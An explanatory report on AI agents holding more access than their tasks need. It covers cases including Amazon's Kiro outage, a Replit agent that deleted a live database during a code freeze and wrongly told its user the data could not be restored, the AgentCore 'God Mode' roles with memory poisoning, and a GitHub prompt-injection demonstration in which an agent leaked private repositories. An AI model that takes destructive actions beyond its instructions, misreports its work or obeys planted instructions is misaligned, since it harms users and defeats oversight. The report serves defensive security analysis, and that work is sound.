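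If the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion, an engineer with the same role probably would not have caused the same outage. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to repair a test system, but it is a drastic way to repair a service that customers are using, and most engineers would have had the reasons for caution described above. An engineer could still have deleted the live system by mistaking it for a test copy.

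A firmer answer would require knowing how many engineers held such a role, for how long, and how often they deleted something live, as well as the same figures for agents. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but its statements about the outage include no figures comparing agents with engineers, and if agents had done little production work, they would have had few opportunities to make mistakes there.

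Even if Amazon is right about the role, the user and the other tools, it doesn't follow that the cause was "not AI". As the sources describe it, the Cost Explorer outage needed both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete. To call the AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that the decision was just as likely with any other kind of tool. Its own security staff write as though the kind of tool makes a large difference. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agentic AI "a qualitative shift in how software operates". The AWS guidance tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes production data for temporary files and deletes it.

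Still, the fact that any tool could have misused the role is a reason to fix permissions first. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro, a faulty script or a tired engineer from doing so, while nobody can guarantee a model's judgment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to production without peer review. Her view supports Amazon's emphasis on access, but it places more responsibility on AWS for how it granted that access than on the engineer who had it.

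### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access, so a colleague now has to check first, whether a person or an agent is doing the work. Jacobs also mentions additional staff training. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile these measures, introduced only after the incident, with the claim that a user was simply at fault. The timing is weak evidence that the AI was to blame, since companies also add checks after purely human mistakes. It is better evidence of a gap in AWS's controls, because one engineer's access had apparently been enough to take down a production service. At the time, leadership was pressing developers to use AI tools every week.

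None of the measures Amazon made public gives Kiro fewer permissions than the engineer running it. The company's general position has since moved in that direction. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that Garman wrote in November 2026 that "at most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it", and that in many cases it should have significantly less. The arrangement the Financial Times's sources described is therefore the most access he considers acceptable.

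Shortly afterwards AWS announced IAM for Agents (IAM stands for identity and access management). According to *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, on the Swiss news site inside-it.ch, it gives agents their own verifiable identity instead of, for instance, an employee's permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* adds that each sub-agent, to which an agent passes part of its work, gets an identity too. A separate identity lets the organisation set an agent's permissions without changing the engineer's, but it doesn't by itself narrow the agent's access.

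### Replit, July 2025: production access by default

Five months before the Cost Explorer outage, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. Replit's customers build software by describing what they want. The customer in this case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Huang writes that Lemkin set limits, with the key constraints in capital letters, and that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth day.

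The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was only a demonstration but held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

heise online reports that Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production at the time, so an agent working on development could change live data by default. Lemkin had not lent the agent an engineer's rights. The code freeze was an instruction to the model and evidently did not remove its permission to write to the database. Like the written rules at PocketOS, the freeze failed to stop a deletion.

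In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund. He did not blame the user. Over the weekend Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically", as Masad put it in a passage quoted by The Stack. Fortune also lists improved rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risk to live code. Masad's frankness also made commercial sense, since he could hardly blame a customer for access that came with the product, whereas Amazon could blame a role that someone inside the company had misconfigured.

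Separating the databases is a stronger remedy than telling the agent to be careful, because a mistake in development then destroys only development data. This protection is "categorical" only while the agent has no other way into production. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the live database, using a token it had found.

Separation alone would also have helped AWS less, because Kiro was apparently repairing a live service and needed some access to production. Deoras, of AWS, recommends in Fortune (2026) that agents get a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can fail safely before they act on production. Testing Kiro's plan in a realistic copy of Cost Explorer might have revealed the damage it would do before any customer lost the service. Someone would still have had to decide whether to give the agent the engineer's full role for the approved repair or one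 with fewer permissions.

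## Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit: one broad role for every agent

Replit's agent could write to a live database because the product came set up that way. Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit also granted broad access by default, in this case to other agents and their data. AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents, and the toolkit is a command-line program for getting one started. In April 2026 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the role the toolkit generated and called the result "Agent God Mode".

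Unit 42 tested agents it had set up itself and reported no attack on a customer. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells software that finds agents with too many permissions, so it benefits when customers worry about them. But any customer can read the role's permissions, and AWS didn't dispute Unit 42's account of them.

### What the toolkit sets up

When a developer deploys an agent, the toolkit creates a runtime for it to run in, a memory store for its conversations and a repository for its container image (a package of the program and the files it needs). It also creates an execution role, which the agent uses whenever it calls AWS. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, part of the toolkit's documentation, says the toolkit generates this role if the developer doesn't name an existing one, and presents this as a benefit under the heading "Instant Setup".

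The toolkit generates a separate role for each agent and includes a code derived from the agent's name in the role's name. These roles all grant the same very broad permissions, so the effect on access is almost the same as if the agents shared one role, though separate roles leave better logs.

An AWS permission with an asterisk in place of a resource's name covers every resource of that kind in the account. Unit 42 found such permissions for four kinds of resource.

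| What the agent could use | What this exposed | What else an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's memory | Conversations with users, and the chance to plant false entries | The memory's identifier |
| Every stored container image | Source code, internal files and configuration, including those of software unrelated to agents | Nothing further |
| Every code interpreter, a sandbox where agents run code | Whatever the interpreter's own role allowed | An interpreter with a more powerful role |
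| Every other agent | Whatever that agent would do on request | An agent with useful access that complied |

The permissions to fetch other agents' images and read their memories were more dangerous together than separately. An agent couldn't read another's memory without knowing its identifier, which is hard to guess. But Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier among its files.

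The permissions in the last two rows of the table let an agent do things its own role does not allow. A code interpreter runs under its own role, so AWS checks the interpreter's permissions, not those of the agent that sent the code. Likewise, an agent that receives a request from another agent acts with its own permissions, as Hardy's compiler did when a user named the billing file. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* tells customers to ensure that an agent's role has no more privileges than anyone who may call the agent. If every agent may call every other, customers can follow this advice only by giving them all the same privileges.

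Reading another agent's memory leaks its contents, but writing to it can change what that agent does later. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) reports that an instruction planted in a second agent's memory carried over into its later sessions. Narrowing the first agent's role afterwards would not remove that instruction.

Torkura ran all four routes in a test environment, and the attack took less than a minute. He co-founded Mitigant, which sells this kind of simulated attack. The memory he read contained production credentials and revenue figures, but these were presumably invented, because his scenario creates both the attacking agent and its victim.

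Both demonstrations start with the attacker in control of one agent, and neither shows how an outsider would gain that control. Prompt injection might be enough if the agent has a tool that runs code, since AWS warns that any code running in an agent's virtual machine can obtain the credentials for the agent's role. An agent that can only look up delivery dates would be much harder to use in this way, whatever its role permits.

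The toolkit also had a separate flaw. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), versions before 0.1.13 did not check who owned a storage location used in building agents, which could let an outsider insert code that then ran in AgentCore. If the agent also had the default role, the outsider would have had the access that Unit 42's demonstration starts with. AWS treated the storage flaw as a vulnerability, with an identifying number, a security bulletin and a corrected version, but responded to the broad role with a warning.

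### Did AWS change the default?

Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details in December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS told Unit 42 in a statement that the generated roles have a "flat permission structure" that doesn't follow least privilege, and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing.

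AWS's answer has some merit, since someone testing one agent in an empty account exposes very little. However, the warning was on a web page, while the toolkit created the role with a single command, so a developer could deploy an agent, even to production, without opening the page. New documentation also doesn't change the roles customers have already created.

As far as the public record shows, AWS left the toolkit's default role broad and moved new projects to a different tool, the AgentCore CLI. In June 2026 the toolkit still generated roles automatically. The sample role in its documentation had account-wide access to images but not the other three account-wide permissions. AWS may have narrowed the default, or the sample may have been incomplete. Torkura described the toolkit that same month as shipping all four permissions, which makes the second explanation more likely.

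The newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, began with the same problem, according to AWS. The April 2026 version of *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* warned that policies created by the CLI "grant broad access to facilitate rapid prototyping" and were unsuitable for production. As of December, AWS says that no single least-privilege policy fits every project, and warns about "broad deployment permissions", the rights of whoever deploys the agent. The agent's own sample role still allows it to fetch every image in the account's region. The role doesn't include account-wide permissions for memories, interpreters or calling other agents, so an agent with it could find another agent's memory identifier but couldn't use it.

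AWS could probably have made the toolkit's role narrower without asking the developer for more information. The toolkit had just created the agent's repository and memory store, so it already had their names. In the toolkit's documentation, the generated role that builds and uploads the image is already limited to a single repository, and the documentation recommends the same limit for agents in production. Some agents do need to read a shared memory or call one another, and a narrow default would have stopped them until a developer added the permission, but the developer would at least have known which permission they were adding.

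Customers can also protect a memory store by attaching an access policy to it, as a consultant noticed in March 2026 (Jinno, *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*). A policy that denies everyone except the store's own agent would block other agents even if they kept the toolkit's broad role, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides any permission. But the customer has to know about the risk and write the policy.

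Broad defaults have also spread to other parts of AWS. On 12 August, AWS (2026) announced role manager, which creates roles automatically when customers set up certain services in its web console. AWS says it can't know in advance what a customer's own code will need, so role manager attaches a policy called PowerUserAccess to roles that will run such code. This policy gives general access to AWS services but doesn't allow managing permissions or account settings. AWS advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow the roles it created before going live.

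The argument about unknown needs is stronger here than for the toolkit, since the author may not have written the program yet, but it doesn't explain all of the broad roles. AWS's *Overview of role templates* assigns the same "power user" template to five of the eight services it lists. One of the five is EventBridge, which passes events from one service to another. AWS's announcement uses that job as its example of a specific task with the permissions already worked out.

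According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, role manager is off by default in most accounts. It is on in accounts opened through AWS's new sign-up process, and those customers cannot turn it off until they activate advanced features. According to AgentCore's current documentation, role manager will also attach a role to an agent where it is enabled. The August directory of templates didn't include AgentCore, so it is unclear how broad that role is. If role manager used the power user template, an agent would get more access than the starter toolkit gave it.

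### The arithmetic of sharing

When agents share one role, unnecessary access grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose a company has ten agents, each of which needs four resources that no other agent needs. The company has to allow 10 × 4 = 40 pairs of agent and resource. If it instead gives all ten agents one role covering all 40 resources, it allows 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, 360 of them unnecessary. Someone who takes over one agent can then reach 40 resources instead of 4.

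If *n* agents each need *k* separate resources, they need *nk* agent-resource pairs in total, but a shared role grants *n*²*k*. Adding an eleventh agent to the example requires four new pairs, but the shared role grants 84, because the new agent gets access to all 44 resources and each of the ten older agents gets access to the new agent's four.

The result depends on how much the agents' needs overlap. Throughout the table, ten agents need four resources each, and only the number they have in common varies.

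| Each agent needs | Resources in the shared role | Pairs needed | Pairs granted | Resources one agent exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of its own | 40 | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 of its own and 2 in common | 22 | 40 | 220 | 22 |
| 4 in common | 4 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Ten copies of one customer-service agent can therefore share a role without gaining any unnecessary access.

Sharing a role also makes each resource as exposed as the least secure agent. Suppose ten agents each have a 2% chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the others, and only one needs the payroll database. An attacker has a 2% chance of reaching payroll through an agent if the roles are separate, but about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if all ten share a role, because taking over any of them is enough. The 2% is invented, and real agents are probably taken over together more often than this assumes, since they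 tend to use the same model and tools. That would lower the 18%, but it would stay well above 2% unless nearly every attack hit all ten at once.

These sums count every resource equally and leave out what the agent can do with it, although permission to delete one customer database may matter more than permission to read 39 manuals. They also understate how much access the AgentCore default gave, because the company in the example listed the 40 resources its agents needed, while the toolkit's role covered everything of the relevant kinds in the account. If the account held 300 images, each agent could fetch all 300, including any that no agent needed. The permissions stopped at the edge of the account, so a customer could have kept a sensitive agent out of the others' reach by running it in a separate account.

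Separate roles don't help much if the agents can still call one another. If each of the ten agents has a role limited to its own four resources but can call the other nine agents, an attacker who controls one may still reach all 40 resources by sending requests to the others.

### Who did it? Shared identities in the logs

A shared role also makes it harder to tell afterwards which agent did what. AWS's CloudTrail log records the identity behind each call, but if ten agents use one role in the same way, the entry for a deleted file may not show which of them deleted it. Surveys suggest that shared accounts for agents are common.

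The toolkit's separate roles avoid this problem when an agent calls AWS directly, but they help less when it acts through a tool or another agent. If a sales agent sends code to the finance team's interpreter and the code deletes a file, the deletion appears under the interpreter's role. If the sales agent asks the finance agent to delete the file, the deletion appears under the finance agent's role. To trace either deletion back to the sales agent, an investigator needs a record of its original request.

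Torkura found that CloudTrail doesn't keep those earlier records by default. According to AWS, CloudTrail can record calls to agents, interpreter sessions, and reads and writes to an agent's memory, but only if the customer switches on an additional category of logging. Even then, AWS hides the contents of memory entries, so the log can show that one agent wrote to another's memory but not what it wrote. Hiding the contents is reasonable because memories may include customers' private conversations, but it leaves the investigator without the most useful piece of evidence.

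Session names can restore some of the traceability lost when agents share a role. A program that takes on an AWS role opens a temporary session, and CloudTrail records the session's name along with the role. If the system that starts the agents names each session after the agent and its task, such as "invoices-job-4417", ten agents can share one role and still leave separate records.

This works only if a trusted system chooses the label. If the agent chooses its own, an attacker who controls it can use another agent's name. AWS warns of the same weakness in a label that AgentCore uses for people. A calling program can state which user the agent is working for, and AgentCore accepts the name as plain text without checking it with the company's sign-in system. AWS therefore advises deriving the name from the caller's verified identity and logging the two together. Where verified names are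 available, it also advises denying the permission to issue tokens from unchecked ones. The sample agent role on AWS's December page still includes that permission.

Each agent also needs its own session, because a label is no use if several agents share the same session credentials or if one agent can read another's.

Labels can get lost when a request passes through several systems. Agents often reach their tools through an AgentCore gateway, and AWS notes that each gateway works under a single role. Requests from different agents may therefore reach a database behind the gateway under the same role. AWS describes a token that names the agent in one field and the user in another, so that every later system can read both, but customers have to build this themselves. They can also match entries across logs by request number to find out who called an agent and what command it ran, provided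 each system recorded the number.

Naming the invoice agent's session doesn't limit its access, so the agent can still reach all 40 resources. AWS lets a program request temporary credentials with fewer permissions than the role has, and suggests using different credentials for each tool an agent connects to. But an agent that can run code in AgentCore can fetch the credentials for its full role and use those instead, so the role itself has to be narrow too.

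### Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role

Anyone who read the AgentCore role could see that it was too broad. Excess access was harder to spot in Agent ID Administrator, a role in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, because the name suggested a narrow job. The role was meant for people who manage the identities of AI agents, but until Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, it also let them take ownership of accounts that had nothing to do with agents.

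The owner of a program's account in Entra can generally add a new credential to it and sign in as that program. An employee with the role for managing a few chatbots could then have taken control of, say, a backup program with access to every mailbox. An attacker would first have needed that role, either as an insider or by stealing an administrator's login, and what they gained would have depended on the account they took over.

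Entra stores agents' identities as a special form of the record it uses for ordinary programs, which probably explains how a permission meant for one also applied to the other. A company reviewing its administrators would have had little reason to worry about this role. Microsoft's fix didn't depend on customers reading anything, unlike AWS's warning about the toolkit.

### One person's rights, a whole channel's questions

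Even an agent with a well-chosen role can reveal information to people who aren't allowed to see it if it answers in a shared channel. Kolhe (2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, and the agent signs in with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent reads the budget and the executive salary schedules, which the officer is allowed to see, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel.

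Each file system checked the officer's rights and correctly allowed access, but nothing checked the rights of the people who read the answer. The usual worry about inherited rights is that an agent will do damage nobody asked for. Here the agent does exactly what a colleague asked and damages nothing.

Kolhe, who works for Okta, a company that sells identity software, proposes that an agent should retrieve only what every member of the channel may see. If the officer can open the budget and the salaries but the analyst can open only the budget, the agent gets a credential for the budget alone. Checking before retrieval is safer than filtering the answer afterwards, because a filter might miss a salary that the agent has worked into a sentence or a total.

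The rule could make an agent nearly useless in a large channel. In a channel with 200 members, the agent has only the rights to each file that all members share, so one outside contractor could reduce its access to almost nothing. Membership also changes, so someone who joins next week may be able to read an answer the agent gave to a smaller audience. It would often be more practical for the agent to reply privately to the analyst, using only documents that both the analyst and the officer may open. Neither method helps if the agent remembers the salaries from an earlier private conversation with the officer, because it can then answer without requesting a file.

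It is hard to tell how often this happens. The scenario is hypothetical, and Kolhe supports it with four serious vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. In all four, an attacker tricked the agent or impersonated a user, and in three the data went to an address the attacker controlled. They show that systems often fail to check where an agent's output goes, but none involved a colleague learning too much from an honest question. Such cases would seldom become public, because the analyst who reads the salary has little reason to report it and the logs record only that the chief financial officer opened a permitted file.

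## GitHub and Salesloft Drift: when outsiders reach a broadly connected agent

In Kolhe's Slack scenario, a colleague learned too much, but outsiders can also exploit an agent's broad access. They can influence the agent through prompt injection, or steal its credentials and use them directly. In May 2025, researchers demonstrated prompt injection against users of the code-hosting service GitHub. Three months later, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of organisations.

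### A public issue that exposed private repositories

Anyone can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which an agent read an issue containing planted instructions. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that held a simple Pacman game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server and, acting as the account's owner, asked the agent to look at the game's open issues.

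The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, followed the instructions in the planted issue. It read the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anybody could see it. This included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Every call used access that the account's owner had granted. Invariant Labs says the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. As with Hardy's compiler, the request came from someone other than the party that had granted the authority.

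Invariant Labs sells tools that detect and block this kind of attack. It built both the attack and the victim, and doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how often. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which gave the user a chance to stop the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figures.

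### Why the user's token mattered

The planted instructions could make the agent do only what the user's token allowed. In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, the coding assistant had about 40 tools for a task that needed two. It was using an older "classic" token with the "repo" scope, which covers every repository the user can reach. Invariant Labs doesn't specify the type of token in its demonstration, but the token must have covered the private repositories and allowed writing.

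GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to particular repositories and operations. The disclosure required reading a private repository and then writing to a public one, so a token that forbids either step would have blocked it.

| Token | Can it read private repositories? | Can it write to the public one? | Could the agent have published private data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, "repo" scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
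| Fine-grained, read-only, all repositories | Yes | No | Only through some other tool |
| Fine-grained, read and write, public repository only | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-grained, read-only, public repository only | No | No | No |

If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, GitHub would not have returned any private content, no matter how completely the planted text fooled the model.

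Parkinson and colleagues point out that the user may next want the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and that the task after that may involve another repository. The user can create a new token each time or a single token for all the likely tasks, but the single token may end up almost as broad as the classic one.

The *Official Technical Assessment* from Defra, the UK's environment department, says government departments using GitHub's MCP server must strictly enforce the use of fine-grained tokens. It also warns that personal access tokens are long-lived and that malware could copy one from a developer's machine.

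GitHub has since made it easier to restrict the agent, though not all of its changes would have stopped the demonstration. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server would hide any tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit. This reduces clutter and failed calls, but the "repo" scope permits writing, so an agent whose token has that scope still sees the write tools. Users can also choose the tools themselves. GitHub (2025) published an example configuration that lists only two, one for reading files and one for reading issues. With that setting the agent could still have read the private repositories, but it couldn't have opened the pull request.

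The same December 2025 announcement introduced "lockdown mode". According to GitHub, an agent in this mode sees only content from users with push access, meaning permission to change the code, when it reads public repositories. This would have hidden the planted issue if the attacker lacked push access. However, outsiders report many of the bugs in a public project, and an agent in lockdown mode would leave those reports out of its summary.

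In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) measured how much narrower permissions help. They had a team of coding agents repair five small Python tasks, with instructions planted in places such as documentation, source files and test output. They compared their own system, which gives each agent only the permissions for its part of the work, with three arrangements that didn't separate the agents' permissions in this way. The action the planted instructions called for succeeded in 3 of 75 runs under their system, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other three. The agents completed about as many repairs under their system (68, against 68 to 72).

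The separation helped because the agent that reads a planted instruction often lacks permission to carry it out. For example, an agent that runs tests may read a planted message telling it to replace a security key, but it cannot edit the source code. A single policy for the whole team, like a shared role, would have to allow that edit. The experiment covers only five tasks, and the researchers were testing their own design, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

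### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

Neither reading private repositories nor writing to public ones would alone have caused the disclosure. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily make an agent send private data out if the agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to instruct the agent and external communication to get the data out.

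GitHub's server provided all three by itself. Users can also create the combination from separate tools that are each harmless alone, and Willison thinks MCP encourages this by making tools easy to mix. When researchers find this kind of vulnerability in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route data takes out. No vendor can do this for a user who has combined tools from several suppliers. The route is also easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image from the web can send data out in the address it requests.

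Checking permissions one at a time therefore isn't enough. An agent that answers customers' emails using their account records needs to read messages from strangers, look up private data and send replies, so it can have the full trifecta without any unnecessary permissions. Another agent might have access to thousands of private files it doesn't need, but read nothing from outsiders and have no way to send anything out. It violates least privilege but is much less exposed to this kind of theft. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, where a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data to the wrong place.

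Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out.

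A user of the GitHub agent can apply the rule in three ways. Lockdown mode removes most of the untrusted input, a token limited to the public repository removes access to private data, and a read-only token removes the ability to publish through GitHub. The token limited to the public repository would be best for summarizing strangers' bug reports. If the agent works across private repositories, the user might prefer lockdown mode.

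The rule applies to a session because an agent keeps what it has read in its working text, even after it loses access to the private file it came from. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the system issuing credentials should record what a session has read. In their worked example, based on the GitHub attack, the system blocks the agent from writing to a public repository even after the agent's permission to read private ones has expired. The same restriction would block a user who legitimately wants to move private code into a public project, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

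Invariant Labs suggests a simpler restriction, which its own product can enforce, of one repository per session. This restriction would have stopped the demonstrated attack without any change to the user's broad token. An ordinary token cannot enforce it, because the token's permissions do not change according to which repository the agent has already opened. But the product can only block calls that pass through it.

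Willison objected to part of Meta's rule in a passage he added to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, if the GitHub agent could read and write only the public repository, it couldn't leak anything private, but planted text might still cause it to damage code that other people download.

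Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. For example, the rule would apparently have allowed the agent in the PocketOS deletion to work unsupervised. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any text planted by an outsider, so the agent apparently had only two of the three properties.

### The Drift thefts

Drift puts a chatbot on a company's website and passes information from its conversations to the company's other systems. The most important is usually Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. The company authorises the connection, and Drift holds an OAuth token that gives it access to the company's Salesforce data. In August 2025 attackers used stolen copies of these tokens to access Salesforce data belonging to Drift's customers.

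The attackers did not need to trick the chatbot, and no published account describes the language model as playing any part in the theft. An ordinary program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to them. The case is therefore good evidence about broad and standing access, but it provides no evidence about how AI agents behave.

Most of the public facts come from Google and Salesloft. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's report on the thefts, which its security firm Mandiant was also investigating for Salesloft. Salesloft published its statements, and later a summary of Mandiant's findings, in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Salesloft had customers to reassure, and it wrongly said early on that only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google reported that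 the attackers had also taken tokens for other services.

The number of victims is uncertain. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen says Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce told the same publication that the attack affected a "small number of customers", which could describe 700 companies if Salesforce meant relative to its whole customer base. Salesloft said it had notified everyone affected but gave no total.

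According to TechRadar, a group calling itself ShinyHunters later claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. The number of companies is close to Google's figure, but that figure was already public, so the match doesn't confirm the claim. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several hundred organisations".

### What the tokens could reach, and for how long

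The attackers used the Salesforce tokens to retrieve customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. Google believes they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data-storage service Snowflake. A stolen chatbot token could therefore help attackers get into systems the chatbot wasn't connected to.

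The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On 12 August the attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen credential and listed the kinds of records the system held. Five days later the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens, some of which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

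The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, argues that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs. This is probably right. A chatbot that takes enquiries may need to look up a visitor or record a new request, but it is hard to see why it would need to export the text of every support case. However, neither Google nor Salesloft published the list of permissions, and customers may have used Drift for different jobs. Cloudflare advises companies to give outside applications only the access they require and not to use administrator accounts for vendors, but it doesn't say whether its own Drift connection used one.

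Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thieves had also stolen valid tokens for services beyond Salesforce, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's S3 storage, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. There is much less public evidence that they used any of these tokens. Google confirmed only that they read email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August.

Neither Google nor Salesloft disclosed when the tokens were due to expire. The Salesforce thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The attackers could therefore use the connection for at least ten days. The revocation ended their access, and there is no sign that any token had expired first. The attackers may have had the tokens for longer, since Salesloft hasn't said when they took them.

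The companies revoked both access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token gives a program access to the data and often expires quickly. A refresh token lets the program obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again, which is useful for a chatbot that runs all night. However, a thief who has a working refresh token, and anything else the service requires to use it, can also keep renewing access.

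Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, and in early September it was still urging customers to cancel them. Any customer who missed the message could have left a stolen key working after Salesloft had dealt with the OAuth tokens.

### What the break-in contributed

Mandiant dates the first suspicious activity to 22 March 2025. The attackers used Salesloft's personal access tokens to get into its GitHub account, download code and search for secrets. They later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. The permissions on the customers' tokens don't explain how the attackers stole them.

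In September, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account or moved from there into the cloud environment. Mandiant's later summary identifies the personal access tokens but doesn't explain how the attackers obtained them. The public record therefore doesn't show whether excessive permissions inside Salesloft helped the attackers move from GitHub to the cloud environment.

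There is better evidence that Salesloft had concentrated its customers' access in one place. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of "any Drift linked organization". Drift had to store and use these tokens, but one credential didn't have to give access to all of them. Storing different customers' tokens separately might have reduced the number of victims, even with the same break-in.

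Salesloft's repairs also suggest that its earlier controls had weaknesses. It stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, replaced secrets found in its code and reduced privileges "to the lowest levels necessary". Companies often tighten everything after an attack, so these changes don't prove that any of those weaknesses caused the theft.

The thieves got the tokens through the break-in, which is why so many organisations lost data at once. The tokens' broad permissions determined how much the thieves could take from each organisation. If a customer's token had let Drift add new enquiries but not read existing support cases, the thieves could not have used it to export those cases. Standing access let them work at any time, even when no visitor was using the chatbot.

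The Google Workspace tokens gave narrower access. Google says they could open only the email accounts that users had specifically connected to Drift. If an administrator had granted access to the whole organisation's mail, one stolen token could have exposed every mailbox. Few accounts were affected, but that may also be because few customers used the email connection, so the comparison with Salesforce doesn't show how much the limit helped.

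Short-lived credentials would have reduced the damage only if the attackers could not get new ones. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, more than two weeks after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens. If the attackers could return to where Drift kept its credentials, they might have collected new ones as the old ones expired.

### A stolen token that didn't work

At least one Drift customer blocked the thieves without narrowing the token's permissions. Okta, an identity-software company, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that attackers tried to enter its Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token. Salesforce refused the request because Okta had restricted access to approved internet addresses and the request came from a different one. Okta had a commercial interest in telling this story, but the control is a standard Salesforce feature. All legitimate Drift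 traffic should have come from a known set of Salesloft addresses, so other customers could have set a similar restriction.

An address check would not have helped the user in the GitHub demonstration, because the agent was sending requests from its usual machine with its own token. The protections suited to that attack would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who sent their requests straight to Salesforce and didn't need the chatbot to read a planted message or a user to approve a tool call.

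A narrower token limits the damage in both cases, because GitHub or Salesforce checks the token's permissions no matter who sends the request. However, it doesn't make an attack easier to notice. Krebs on Security describes what the security specialist Joshua Wright calls "authorization sprawl", in which attackers move between systems using access that an organisation has already granted. Such attacks often escape detection because the requests stay within a legitimate user's permissions. Cloudflare learned of the thefts only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it, eleven days after the attacker first signed in.

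## Experiments on whether agents use more privilege than a task needs

In 2026 several research groups offered models more privilege than a task needed and counted how often they used it. They were testing a common defence of broad access, that a capable agent, like a good engineer, will leave alone whatever it doesn't need. If that is right, an agent's excess permissions are mostly harmless as long as no outsider takes over the agent or its credentials. Such restraint wouldn't have helped Drift's customers, because the thieves used the tokens without the chatbot.

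### Six tools that all work

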